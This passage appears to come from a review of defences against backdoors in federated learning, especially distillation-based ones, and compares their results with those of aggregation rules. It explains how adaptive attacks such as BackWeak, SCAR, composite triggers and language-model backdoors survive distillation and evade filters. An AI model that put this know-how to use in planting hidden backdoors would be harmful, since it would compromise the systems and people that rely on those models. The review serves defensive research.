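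RKD's main tests range from $\alpha = 0.9$ to $\alpha = 0.3$, but they also change the attack, using the distributed attack at 0.9, for example, and A3FL at 0.3. A better comparison keeps the attack fixed, with 60% of clients using F3BA on Fashion-MNIST, and lowers $\alpha$ from 0.7 to 0.3 and 0.1. Alharbi and colleagues report that accuracy fell for every method and that RKD kept the best balance between accuracy and security. At 0.1, some of the other defences had low attack success only because their models had collapsed.

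Zhu and colleagues tested BDPFL against the distributed attack, varying $\alpha$ from 10 to 0.05. BDPFL kept attack success below 10%, with some loss of accuracy, and they conclude that BDPFL is almost independent of how the data are distributed. But attack success also fell considerably without a defence as $\alpha$ decreased and the data became more uneven, so a low rate at $\alpha = 0.05$ is weaker evidence for BDPFL than the same rate at $\alpha = 10$.

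BDPFL may work better on uneven data than Fed-NAD because its private models also learn from the client's copy of the global model, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

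## How much clean reference data is needed, and can it be synthetic?

Most of these defences need reference data that no attacker has tampered with. This data, often described in papers as "a small clean dataset", must meet four requirements: it must contain enough examples, have labels if the method uses them, resemble the clients' data, and be free of triggers. Meeting one requirement does not guarantee the others. For example, a server could collect 100,000 photographs from the web, but they would have no labels and look nothing like the scans that a group of hospitals trains on.

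| Scheme | Holder | Amount | Labels | Match with the clients' data | Free of triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKD | Server | 5% of the test set | Yes | Same dataset | Required |
| RKD | Server | 16% of the training data | No | Same dataset | Yes, in the tests |
| BadCleaner | Server | Small | No | – | Required |
| FMDL | Client | 5% of the training data | Yes | Client's own data | Required |

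The percentages correspond to very different amounts of data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so RKD's server would hold 8,000 of them. If 30 clients share the other 42,000, each has 1,400 on average, and the server has almost six times as many images as a typical client. The NCI1 dataset contains 4,110 graphs, with 822 in the test set, and MultiKD's server holds 5% of that test set, which is only about 41 graphs.

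Both methods used reference data from the same dataset as the clients' data, which a real server may be unable to do. In *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks*, Alharbi (2025) acknowledges that collecting RKD's unlabelled set may be impractical, particularly if the clients' data are very diverse, and suggests using synthetic data instead.

### How much is enough?

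*FMDL* reports that 1% clean data reduced the average attack success rate from 99.04% to 35.93%, while 20% reduced it to below 5%. The 1% figure, like *FMDL*'s other backdoor results, matches one that Li and colleagues published for neural attention distillation (NAD) on a single network. In their experiments, 5% clean data left an attack success rate of 7.22%, and 20% brought it close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues varied MultiKD's clean data from 1% to 9% on NCI1 and found much less effect. As the amount increased, attack success fell slightly and clean accuracy rose gradually. If these are percentages of the test set, as in the main experiments, the server had between 8 and 74 graphs, far fewer than the 500 CIFAR-10 images in NAD's smallest reference set.

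Zhang and colleagues explain that the clean graphs do not need to cover the whole data distribution. They serve as "anchor signals" that steer the student away from suspicious patterns, and a few are enough. But the two methods also differ in ways that could produce the same result:

- NAD's teacher learns from the clean data itself, so a smaller set gives the student a worse teacher as well as fewer examples. MultiKD's teachers learn from the clients' data, however little the server has.
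- NAD has to remove a fully trained backdoor in one attempt, while MultiKD repairs the model after every round.
- With ten passes and batches of 64, NAD makes about 80 updates on 500 images and 1,570 on 10,000. If MultiKD's server uses batches of 128, as its clients do, 8 graphs and 74 graphs both fit into one batch, and the server makes ten updates per round in either case.

Some of MultiKD's accuracy gain may not be real, because the server's graphs may have stayed in the test set. If a model scored 100% on those graphs and 70% on the rest of the test set, increasing the clean data from 1% to 9% would raise its measured accuracy from 70.3% to 72.7% without any improvement on new graphs.

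The experiment does not establish the minimum amount of clean data needed. On NCI1, the UGBA attack succeeded 89.12% of the time without a defence and roughly 10% of the time or less when the defence used about eight clean graphs. Eight graphs contain little information about chemistry, so the backdoor may be fragile enough for almost any further training to disrupt it. Repeating the test with eight randomly generated graphs would help settle this.

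### When the reference data contain triggers

Triggers in the reference data can strengthen or weaken a backdoor, depending on who labels the examples. Suppose some of the server's reference images are stop signs with a yellow square. In the linear sign classifier, the backdoored global model has the weights (2, 5) and gives these signs a probability of 0.95 for "speed limit". A clean teacher gives them 0.12. The gradient for the trigger weight $w_2$ is then

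$$(0.95 - 0.12) \times 1 = 0.83$$

so training lowers $w_2$, which clean signs could never do.

The correction still works if a few teachers have the backdoor. With one backdoored teacher in ten, the average probability is 0.20, and a student that matches it while keeping $w_1 = 2$ reaches $w_2 \approx 0.6$, well below the value of 2 that the backdoor must exceed to work. With six in ten, the average is 0.62 and $w_2$ is about 2.5, so the backdoor survives.

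By contrast, a new student with a single backdoored teacher starts with $w_2 = 0$ and learns the backdoor from the triggered signs. Wu and colleagues' limit of 10% triggered images on MNIST applies to this kind of case, since their teacher was the old, backdoored global model.

If the reference data have labels, the attacker may have changed those too. MultiKD and NAD would then train the student directly on the attacker's target class. Correct labels train the student away from that class. When Li and colleagues retrained backdoored networks on images that contained the trigger but had their true labels, the success rate of BadNets fell from 100% to below 5% with little loss of accuracy. Against the clean-label attack, this retraining worked much less well than NAD.

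They also suggest that ordinary fine-tuning may sometimes do this by accident. Training images are often shifted slightly to add variety, which leaves black edges that may resemble BadNets' black-and-white trigger. The shifted images keep their correct labels. This could help explain why fine-tuning removes BadNets more easily than some other backdoors.

RKD's unlabelled data might therefore be safer than labelled data from the same untrusted source, as long as most of the selected teachers are honest. But the protection is weaker than in the linear example because Alharbi and colleagues average logits instead of probabilities. One very confident poisoned teacher that passes the filters could determine the target for every triggered image.

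### Why not simply fine-tune?

A server with clean, labelled data could fine-tune the global model without teachers. It would run only one model, and it could use secure aggregation because it would need only the average of the clients' updates.

More labelled data also reduces distillation's advantage over fine-tuning. In the NAD experiments with 5% clean data, the average attack success rate was about 30 percentage points higher after fine-tuning than after NAD. With 20% clean data, the gap was about ten points.

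Fine-tuning is not a dependable substitute, since three of the four backdoors that Wei and colleagues tested survived it even with all the clean data available. But a paper that proposes distillation on labelled data should at least show that distillation does better than fine-tuning on the same examples, and this comparison is missing for MultiKD.

The case for using client models as teachers is stronger when the server has no labels to fine-tune on, as in RKD and BadCleaner. The lack of labels is a more serious obstacle for some tasks than others. A few people could label 8,000 CIFAR-10 images quickly, but labelling 8,000 medical scans would take a specialist many hours.

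### Synthetic images made with a poisoned teacher

Data-free distillation avoids the need for real examples by generating inputs or using unrelated ones. DROP, for instance, distils on generated images. In a common version, a generator looks for inputs $x$ on which the teacher $T$ and the student $S$ disagree most:

$$\max_x D_{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

The student then trains to match the teacher on these inputs, and the process repeats. This concentrates training on what the student has not yet learned, but Hong and colleagues show that it can also lead the generator to produce the trigger. A backdoored teacher reacts to the trigger but a new student does not, so they disagree strongly on images that contain it.

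In the linear example, suppose the teacher has the weights (2, 5) and the student has already learned (2, 0). They agree on every clean sign, so they differ only on the yellow square. The search therefore favours the trigger more strongly as the student improves at the real task.

Hong and colleagues tested a method of this kind, ZSKT, with ten backdoors on CIFAR-10. The table shows the six that passed to the student most often. It lists attack success rate, then clean accuracy, both in per cent. The last column is for students that learned from 10,000 clean images. ABD is the defence that Hong and colleagues propose.

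| Backdoor | ZSKT | ZSKT with ABD | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, grid | 96.9 / 71.9 | 0.7 / 68.3 | 4.3 / 74.6 |
| Trojan, small square | 96.8 / 80.9 | 33.3 / 71.7 | 1.7 / 72.9 |
| Trojan, watermark | 93.9 / 82.7 | 22.5 / 78.2 | 11.1 / 77.5 |
| Blend | 74.4 / 77.0 | 23.1 / 71.5 | 4.3 / 78.0 |
| Trojan, large square | 57.2 / 80.5 | 9.3 / 75.2 | 17.8 / 72.6 |
| BadNets, square | 37.8 / 80.8 | 1.9 / 77.9 | 9.1 / 76.2 |

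The other four backdoors had success rates between 0% and 17.5% with ZSKT. Hong and colleagues suggest that triggers spread across the whole image are harder to pass on. That fits some of their results, but the Blend and watermark triggers are also spread out and both transferred well.

Clean accuracy does not reveal the problem. In four of the six rows, the student trained on synthetic images was more accurate than the one trained on real images. More realistic images do not help either. CMI produces more realistic images than ZSKT, but the square BadNets backdoor had a success rate of 95.9% in its student, compared with 37.8% in ZSKT's.

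When Hong and colleagues replaced the 16-layer teacher with a 40-layer one, the success rate of the BadNets grid attack after ZSKT fell from 96.9% to 4.6%. A defence that passes a test with one teacher architecture may therefore fail with another.

### Looking for the trigger

ABD has two parts. The first detects suspicious images by shuffling the channels in the teacher's last few layers. Ordinary images activate many channels, so shuffling usually ruins the teacher's predictions. A trigger relies on a few strongly activated channels, and its effect often survives. If $\tilde{T}$ is the shuffled teacher, each image gets the score

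$$\log D_{KL}\big(\tilde{T}(x)\,\|\,T(x)\big)$$

A low score means shuffling changed little and the image may contain a trigger. In one test, a triggered image had a lower score than a clean one in about 98% of random pairs. ABD steers the generator away from low-scoring images. If the images already exist, ABD gives suspicious ones less weight when training the student. A server could use the same score to check real reference data.

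The second part works on the student near the end of training. It searches for a single perturbation that changes the student's outputs on as many images as possible, then trains the student to ignore it. Suppose the student in the linear example has picked up the backdoor and the search finds the yellow square. A simple penalty on the squared change in score is $w_2^2$, with a gradient of $2w_2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies $w_2$ by 0.8, so it falls from 5 to below 2 in five steps, compared with about 18,000 for weight decay alone. But if the search finds a different pattern, $w_2$ does not change.

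This happens in practice too. Against the BadNets grid, the search alone reduced attack success only from 87.8% to 76.2%, which Hong and colleagues attribute to stronger perturbations that hid the trigger from the search. Shuffling alone reduced attack success to 0.3%. Against the watermark, attack success was 57.0% with shuffling, 44.1% with the search, and 22.5% with both. Across all ten backdoors, ABD lowered average attack success from 48% to 10% and clean accuracy from 78% to 72%.

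### Synthetic data with several teachers

Hong and colleagues studied one teacher at a time and left ensembles of client models to later work. *DSBP* (Li, Wu and Li, 2025) proposes a data-free defence with several teachers for a server that has no clean examples. The student learns the teachers' combined outputs on reconstructed clean samples while training to be insensitive to samples with synthetic triggers. Poisoned inputs produce similar internal features, and the trigger generator uses this similarity to speed up the process.

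The second goal gives DSBP a direct way to change the weights that respond to a trigger, which distillation on clean data lacks. *DSBP* reports that the average attack success rate across three kinds of backdoor and three datasets fell from 96.6% to 2.3% in 300 rounds.

The result depends on whether the reconstructed samples are clean. Without real data, the server presumably has to reconstruct them from the models it receives, some of which may be malicious. Using several teachers should be safer than using ZSKT with a single poisoned teacher. If one teacher in ten has the backdoor and the server averages probabilities, the trigger can change each averaged probability by at most 0.1, so a search for inputs where the student and teachers disagree is less likely to find the trigger. This protection disappears if most of the teachers share a backdoor.

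The generated triggers must also resemble the real one. This is plausible for a yellow square but harder to achieve for semantic backdoors, such as the green cars used by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. A student that learned to ignore the colour green might lose accuracy on ordinary images, such as those of frogs.

### Images from outside the federation

Alharbi takes the synthetic images from a source that the clients cannot influence. Her defence, SD-CSFL, prompts the image generator Stable Diffusion for stylised pictures of each class, with features such as bold brushstrokes. The server has 14,523 of these for CIFAR-10 and 20,475 for a dataset of 525 bird species. Each prompt specifies the class, so the pictures don't need to be labelled separately.

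SD-CSFL does not distil on these images. It uses them to decide which client models to average. The server measures how uncertain each model is through the entropy of its predictions:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Predicted probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) have an entropy of 0.11, while (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have an entropy of 0.95. The server averages each client's entropy over the images and rejects the clients with the highest and lowest averages. Alharbi reports that accuracy rose by up to 35% and backdoor success fell by up to 80% when the clients' data were very uneven.

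The filter can discard many honest clients. In one comparison, 40% of the clients were malicious and the server kept only those between the 30th and 70th percentiles. With 30 clients, the server would keep 12 and reject at least six of the 18 honest ones, even if it caught every attacker. A careful attacker could also train a backdoored model whose entropy on trigger-free pictures looks normal.

Alharbi's images could replace RKD's unlabelled set, but using an independent source does not by itself make distillation safe. Hong and colleagues distilled with patches of a single outside photograph, and at least three of the ten backdoors still transferred to the student with success rates above 90%. The linear example suggests why unusual images may be riskier. Suppose a patch shows no sign ($x_1 = 0$) but has a trace of yellow ($x_2 = 0.1$). The backdoored teacher gives it a probability of 0.62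 for "speed limit", and a clean student gives 0.50. For a stop sign with the same trace of yellow, the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.12. The patch therefore pushes the student towards the backdoor about twice as strongly, because it has no ordinary feature to outweigh the yellow.

Stylised pictures of the right classes should be less risky than random patches, since they still contain recognisable objects. Testing this would require distilling the same poisoned teachers on stylised pictures, random patches and real images.

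## Can a backdoor be built to survive distillation?

An adaptive attacker knows which defence the target uses and trains against it. If the defence is distillation, the attacker may know only that someone will distil the model, or may also know the loss, the filters and the kind of reference data.

Distillation defences rely on one or more of three assumptions: a backdoored teacher's outputs on clean inputs carry no trace of the trigger, the reference data are clean, and a poisoned model looks unusual. Researchers have built attacks that violate each assumption, though they mostly tested them with one teacher and one new student rather than in a federation.

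### Anti-distillation backdoors

In 2021, Ge and colleagues built the first backdoor meant to survive distillation, the anti-distillation backdoor attack (ADBA). The attacker simulates distillation while training the teacher, using a second model in place of the future student (Chen, Li and colleagues, *Taught Well Learned Ill*, 2025).

In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) reimplemented ADBA and compared it with their own attack. They distilled each teacher into three kinds of student on clean images that the attacker had not used. They also applied each trigger to unattacked models. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with the teacher's clean accuracy in the last column. ImageNet-50 is a set of larger photographs in 50 classes.

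| Dataset | Attack | Teacher | Students | Models without a backdoor | Teacher's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ADBA | 97.6 | 91.6–95.6 | 94.4–96.4 | 73.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | BackWeak | 100.0 | 93.1–99.2 | 3.4–4.9 | 88.0 |
| ImageNet-50 | ADBA | 90.1 | 53.8–62.0 | 0.8–1.2 | 27.3 |
| ImageNet-50 | BackWeak | 99.9 | 69.7–81.4 | 2.4–5.8 | 71.7 |

On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger worked just as well on models without a backdoor. It acted as a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes ordinary networks misclassify almost any image. High attack success in the students is therefore not evidence that a backdoor passed to them. When Wang and Zhao weakened the trigger until it no longer affected clean models, the students' attack success rate fell to between 7% and 19%.

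On ImageNet-50, clean models did not respond to the trigger from the start, but planting the backdoor cut the teacher's accuracy from 74.1% to 27.3%, a drop any server would detect. Wang and Zhao had no access to ADBA's code and were promoting a rival attack, so the original version may have worked better.

BackWeak is stronger evidence that a real backdoor can survive. Its trigger doesn't work on clean models, the teacher loses less than three percentage points of accuracy, and most of the backdoor's effect transfers to the students. Even with a plain white patch as the trigger, attack success in CIFAR-10 students was 75% to 91%, depending on the kind of distillation. By contrast, the ten ordinary backdoors that Hong and colleagues tested with distillation on clean images reached at most 17.8%.

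Wang and Zhao suggest that an ordinary backdoor is almost separate from the model's main task and so leaves clean outputs nearly unchanged. They designed BackWeak to link the two, so that the backdoor also slightly shifts the teacher's outputs on clean images. The student learns from those shifts, so the argument that it cannot learn the backdoor without seeing the trigger no longer applies.

### Triggers made of ordinary parts

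A backdoor can also survive distillation on clean data if parts of its trigger occur there naturally. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found that earlier backdoors in language models mostly did not pass to students. They then built a trigger from several words or word fragments that often appear separately in distillation texts, and this backdoor did transfer in four model families. The attacker has to anticipate what the reference data will contain, which is easier if the server uses a well-known public dataset.

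For example, suppose the trigger for the linear sign classifier is a yellow square together with a white stripe, and a backdoored teacher adds 1.5 to the score for each. A stop sign with both parts scores −2 + 3 = 1, so the teacher calls it a speed limit. A stop sign with only one part scores −0.5, so the teacher still calls it a stop sign, but gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.38 instead of a clean teacher's 0.12. A new student that matches the teacher on signs with only the square and signs with only the stripe learns both weights of 1.5. It then has the whole backdoor, even though no reference image contained the whole trigger and the teacher classified them all correctly.

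Honest teachers would weaken this attack. If one teacher in ten has the backdoor and the server averages the teachers' probabilities, the student learns a weight of only about 0.23 for each part, and a stop sign with both parts gets a score of −1.55. The backdoor works only if at least six of the ten teachers have it.

*INK* (2023) describes the general problem as that of a poisoned labeller. An attacker usually cannot reach the student's training data, but the backdoored teacher labels those data. In its experiments, INK's backdoors succeeded about as often in the students as in the teacher, and sometimes more often, while four ordinary backdoors mostly failed to transfer.

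### Backdoors that appear only after distillation

A server might check each teacher for backdoors before distillation. Chen and colleagues designed an attack, SCAR, to pass such a check. The backdoored teacher classifies images correctly even when they contain the trigger, but students distilled from it on clean data misclassify images with the trigger.

On CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded 1.5% of the time on the teacher and 77% to 99.9% of the time on its students. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the success rates were 2.1% for the teacher and 53% to 92% for the students. Neural Cleanse, a detector that tries to reconstruct triggers, found nothing in two of three teachers and flagged the wrong classes in the third. Chen and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the student even if the teacher and the data have passed every check.

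Wang and Zhao doubt that SCAR plants a backdoor. They built a simplified version of SCAR in which the trigger already misleads ordinary networks and the teacher learns to resist it. With the strongest trigger, the attack success rate was 1.5% on the teacher and 84% to 88% on the students. With BackWeak's trigger, which clean models ignore, the rate on the students was about 2%.

On this account, the student still learns nothing about the trigger from clean reference data, but this hurts the defender because it keeps the student from learning the teacher's resistance to the trigger.

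The original results fit this explanation in part. Chen and colleagues choose SCAR's trigger in advance to mislead an ordinary teacher and its student, and replacing it with a white patch cut attack success in students to about 1% or 2%. Their table lists exactly 0% attack success for every benign model, which is hard to reconcile with such a trigger, so they probably didn't apply it when measuring those figures. But leaving out the simulated student during training also cut attack success on one student from 86% to 31%, so the trigger's effect on ordinary networks is unlikely to explain everything.

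Excluding malicious teachers can keep out a real backdoor, but it doesn't protect against a pattern that misleads clean models. The server would have to train the student to resist such patterns, as the second part of Hong and colleagues' ABD does.

### Poisoned reference data with a clean teacher

Triggered images in the reference data can help a defender if clean teachers label them correctly. Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) removed this protection in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*. Their attacker adds triggered images that look normal to a person but that a clean teacher mistakes for the target class. The student learns the backdoor from these wrong answers, even though the teacher has no backdoor.

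They report that the attack still works at a poisoning rate of 10% and that the student remains accurate on clean images. They define the rate as a share of the images in one class, so on CIFAR-10 a rate of 10% means 500 deer images, or 1% of the training set.

The attack succeeds because the student associates the target class with the visible patch. In principle, the student could instead copy the teacher's mistake exactly, reacting only to the subtle changes that caused it.

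In a federation, this attack could defeat an honest majority. If every honest teacher misclassifies the images, the mean, the median and a majority vote all give the wrong class. Fooling several different models at once is harder than fooling one, but client models trained from the same global model may share many weaknesses, and a malicious client receives that global model too. The attacker would still need to get images into the server's reference data, which is realistic for data collected from the web but much less so for a private set photographed by the server's operator.

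The teacher's reaction to the trigger matters in language models too. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) examines students that learn from a teacher's probabilities for text the students generate. Removing the differences between the teacher's probabilities with and without the trigger substantially reduced the student's backdoor behaviour.

### Poisoned models that look normal

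Filters like the one in RKD work only if malicious models differ noticeably from honest ones. *A Knowledge Distillation-Based Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) traces much of this difference to the way attackers relabel poisoned images. Training a model to label a picture of a cat as "truck" lowers its score for "cat", while honest clients' training raises that score. In a simulated round with four malicious clients and 96 honest ones, the malicious updates stood out clearly in both distance and direction.

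Their attack uses distillation to reduce the difference. The malicious client uses the current global model as a teacher, which keeps its own model's behaviour closer to normal while that model learns the backdoor. They report higher attack success than with earlier methods, including against defences that had stopped those methods.

*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) hides the backdoor in the model's internal features, so that the later layers receive similar features for triggered images and ordinary images of the target class. Zhu, Li and colleagues report that the backdoor still worked 1,000 rounds after the attacker had left, whereas conventional backdoors typically faded after 100 to 200. The attacker controlled a single client and did not know the server's aggregation rule, so the attack was not tailored to a particular defence. It could still make MultiKD less effective, because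 MultiKD relies on backdoored models having abnormal attention.

### Keeping a backdoor in the starting weights

The attacker's task is easier against most federated defences than these experiments with new students suggest. In FedDF, FedRAD, MultiKD and RKD, the student starts as an average of client models, so a backdoor only has to remain in the weights while the student trains on clean data.

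Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested FedDF and FedRAD with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and unevenly distributed data. On CIFAR-10, the distributed backdoor attack, Neurotoxin and their own F3BA all got past both defences. None of the three attacks needs a backdoor that can transfer to a new student.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, the two older attacks soon faded as honest updates outweighed them, but F3BA persisted. Fang and Chen's F3BA changes the weights that matter least to the ordinary task, although Alharbi and colleagues describe it as changing the most important ones. Targeting these weights may explain why the attack lasts, because training on clean data does little to change a weight that barely affects clean outputs, as with $w_2$ in the linear example.

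### RKD against an anti-distillation backdoor

Alharbi and colleagues tested RKD against a federated version of ADBA on CIFAR-10, with 20%, 40% and 60% malicious clients. They report that RKD detected and mitigated the attack better than the other defences. They show these results only as a graph, but claim attack success rates below 17% across their experiments.

RKD's filters probably did more than distillation to stop ADBA. In RKD's ablation, removing the filters let attacks through, while removing distillation mainly reduced accuracy. However, that ablation used the distributed attack and F3BA, not ADBA. Running ADBA against RKD with the filters switched off would show whether they were what stopped it.

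The way Alharbi and colleagues adapted the attack also limits what the test can show. They treat the global model as the teacher and the clients as the students, whereas RKD distils knowledge from the client models into the global one. The malicious clients therefore did not prepare their models to pass a backdoor to RKD's student, which an attacker who knew the defence would do.

The trigger may also have been weaker than in Wang and Zhao's reimplementation. If it had misled clean CIFAR-10 models more than 90% of the time, attack success would have stayed above 90% even with a perfect filter.

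### Tests by attackers who know the defence

The table lists the most adaptive attacks in the published tests of several defences.

| Defence | Attack | What the attack adapts to |
|---|---|---|
| MultiKD | Opt-GDBA | Each malicious client gets its own optimised trigger |
| BDPFL | PFedBA | The main task in personalised learning |
| RKD | A3FL | The current global model |
| RKD | Federated ADBA | Distillation from the global model to clients |
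| ExpGuard | Disguised predictions | The range of honest predictions |

Only the attack on ExpGuard targets the defence's own way of detecting malicious clients, and it aims to lower accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. *FMDL* reports no backdoor test in a federation. BadCleaner's claims concern existing state-of-the-art attacks. FedRAD's hardest published test did not include a backdoor. It had ten honest clients and twenty malicious ones, of which ten were noisy and ten mislabelled their data. Sturluson and colleagues measured a 60% error rate for FedRAD in this test and found that no other method made any progress.

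Results against a fixed list of attacks overstate a defence's security because an attacker may find one that works better than any on the list. Researchers can also tune the defence's thresholds and loss weights until it stops the attacks they have chosen. A real attacker chooses an attack after the defence is set and can try another if it fails.

In Fang and Chen's experiments, Bulyan, which excludes outlying updates, largely stopped the standard version of the F3BA attack. After they adjusted the attack to Bulyan's rule, it reached a high success rate on both datasets.

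They also tested progressively stronger versions of an attack against CRFL, a defence that clips the model's weights and adds noise. On Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary backdoor training succeeded 50.8% of the time after 50 rounds. Adding F3BA's weight changes raised this to 71.4%, and optimising the trigger as well raised it to 98.8%.

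## How do these defences compare with aggregation-based ones?

Most aggregation-based defences need no teachers or reference data and take little computation, but they can act only on what the clients' updates reveal.

### Distance and order

If $n$ clients send updates and the server allows for $m$ malicious ones, Krum adds up each update's distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. This requires $m < (n-2)/2$, according to *FLAB* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Trimmed mean removes the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest values of each weight and averages the rest.

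Suppose five clients send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 5.0 for one weight, and the last value comes from an attacker. The plain average is 1.82. With $m = 1$, Krum's totals are 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 7.6, so it selects 1.1, which has the lowest total. Trimmed mean drops 0.7 and 5.0 and averages the rest to get 1.13. If the attacker had sent 1.2 instead, trimmed mean would have included it in the average. Both rules work best against attackers who send extreme values.

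### Similarity and sign

FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates have a high cosine similarity to one another, on the assumption that malicious clients pursuing the same goal send unusually similar updates. It cannot detect a lone attacker, because no other malicious client is sending similar updates. Alharbi and colleagues add that it may penalise honest clients with similar data.

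The robust learning rate (RLR) looks at whether clients agree on the direction of each change. For weight $j$, the server adds up the signs of the updates $\Delta_{i,j}$ and reverses its learning rate $\eta$ if the total is too small:

$$\eta_j = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_i \text{sign}(\Delta_{i,j})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose ten clients take part and $\theta = 4$. Nine honest clients have no reason to change the weight on the yellow square, so by chance four raise it slightly and five lower it slightly. One attacker raises it a lot. The signs sum to zero, which is below $\theta$, so the server lowers the weight instead of raising it. With five attackers and the honest clients split three to two in favour of raising it, the sum is 8 − 2 = 6, which is above $\theta$, so the server accepts the change.

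Like the median of the weights, RLR can also undo what a single honest client has learned from rare data, such as reindeer signs.

### Clipping, noise and certificates

Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a set limit. In the earlier model-replacement example, clipping the attacker's update from 3.00 to 0.30 would lower the new global value from 0.80 to 0.53.

FLAME first groups client models with HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that RKD also uses, and removes the outliers. It then clips the remaining updates and adds noise to weaken any backdoor that is left. RKD clusters clients by a single similarity score each, whereas FLAME clusters them by their full set of weights. Alharbi and colleagues argue that clustering becomes unreliable in so many dimensions.

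CRFL clips the global model's weights and adds noise to them. It classifies an input by a vote among many noisy copies of the final model. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, a small change in the weights cannot alter the result. CRFL can therefore certify that a backdoor below a calculated size would not change the prediction for that input. The certificate does not cover stronger attacks, and Fang and Chen defeated CRFL.

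### FLTrust and FLAB

FLTrust, like MultiKD, uses clean reference data. The server trains on its own small clean dataset and compares each client's update with its own update. It gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction, and it rescales them all to the length of its own so that attackers gain no advantage by scaling up theirs.

In the linear sign classifier, suppose the server's own update is (0.2, 0), where the second weight is for the yellow square. FLTrust gives little weight to a malicious update of (0.2, 0.5), whose cosine similarity to the server's update is 0.37, but an update of (0.2, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.89 and keeps most of its weight. An attacker can therefore get past FLTrust by planting the backdoor in small steps.

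FLAB, a defence from 2026, tries to work out which class the attackers are targeting. It examines the bias terms in the classifier's last layer, one for each class. For a batch of training images, the gradient for class $m$'s bias is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_m} = \bar{p}_m - q_m$$

where $\bar{p}_m$ is the average probability that the model gives the class and $q_m$ is the share of images with that label. Suppose 20 of an attacker's 64 images carry a trigger and the false label "bird", and the global model still classifies everything correctly. The gradient for "bird" is then about −20/64 = −0.31, while an honest client's gradients are close to zero.

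In FLAB, the server measures how far each client's lowest bias gradient lies from the median of that client's other bias gradients. It uses these gaps to flag suspicious clients, finds the class that most of their updates point to, and removes every update that points to that class. Wang and colleagues report that FLAB still works when more than 80% of clients are malicious. This is plausible because attackers who share a target are easier to spot when there are more of them.

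Attackers with different target classes would be harder to spot, because no single class would stand out. The formula also suggests a problem if the global model already has the backdoor. The model would then label the triggered images as birds, so $\bar{p}_m$ would rise to match $q_m$ and the gradient would almost vanish. RKD has a similar weakness because it relies on a clean global model.

### Tests by the authors of distillation defences

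Zhang and colleagues compared MultiKD with FLAME, FoolsGold and two defences designed for graphs, CertGNN and FedTGE. CertGNN splits each test graph into parts and takes a majority vote, while FedTGE filters out clients according to an energy score. The table gives percentages averaged over the 16 combinations of dataset and attack.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
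| None | 62.3 | 74.7 |
| FLAME | 26.8 | 78.5 |
| FoolsGold | 29.8 | 79.7 |
| CertGNN | 34.9 | 71.9 |
| FedTGE | 35.3 | 74.6 |
| MultiKD | 3.8 | 78.4 |

MultiKD had the lowest attack success rate in all 16 cases. The gap was widest on AIDS under the UGBA attack, where FLAME left a rate of 94.54%, slightly more than with no defence, and MultiKD left 3.57%. It was much smaller on PROTEINS under the Motif attack, where FLAME left 9.38% and MultiKD left 2.08%. FLAME's accuracy was higher there, at 74.13% compared with 69.65%, so an operator who cares more about accuracy might prefer it in that case.

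FLAME and FoolsGold used no clean data, whereas MultiKD trained on correctly labelled graphs in every round. A fairer comparison would include FLTrust, which also uses a clean dataset, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Alharbi and colleagues tested it. The accuracy figures suggest that labelled data are not the only reason MultiKD raised accuracy, since FLAME and FoolsGold raised it by at least as much, presumably by limiting the malicious clients' influence.

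In tests where clients had uneven data, Zhang and colleagues compared MultiKD only with FedTGE. UGBA's attack success rate was 96.45% against FedTGE and 1.03% against MultiKD. However, FedTGE was more accurate than MultiKD, by eight percentage points under UGBA and ten under Opt-GDBA.

Alharbi and colleagues report that RKD kept attack success lower than FLAME, FoolsGold and RLR did, while maintaining high accuracy. They show the results only as graphs. RKD's advantage was clearest with uneven data and many attackers. With evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, the other methods were also somewhat effective against A3FL when 20% or 40% of clients were malicious, and against F3BA at 20%.

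When testing SPFL, Liu and colleagues found that RLR kept attack success near 10% if only one attacker acted in each round, but usually did no better than federated averaging if several attackers worked together. Raising $\theta$ on CIFAR-10 helped but reduced accuracy further. SPFL withstood all of these attacks, but its figures are for personalised models, whereas RLR protects a single global model.

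### Tests by other researchers

Fang and Chen found that three attacks got past FedDF and FedRAD on CIFAR-10. Their experiments are a useful check on distillation because they developed neither defence. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger set of independent results for aggregation rules. It tests many defences under the same conditions, but does not include any that use distillation.

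The CIFAR-10 federation had 100 clients with uneven data ($\alpha = 0.5$), ten of them malicious, and the server drew ten clients at random in each round. In the main tests, the attackers poisoned their data for 300 rounds without scaling their updates. In a separate test, all ten attackers took part in a single round and scaled their updates. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the last 30 rounds for the 300-round attacks.

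| Defence | Fixed trigger, 300 rounds | A3FL, 300 rounds | IBA, 300 rounds | Fixed trigger, one scaled round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 31.9 | 100.0 | 75.8 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RLR | 11.3 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 0.0 |
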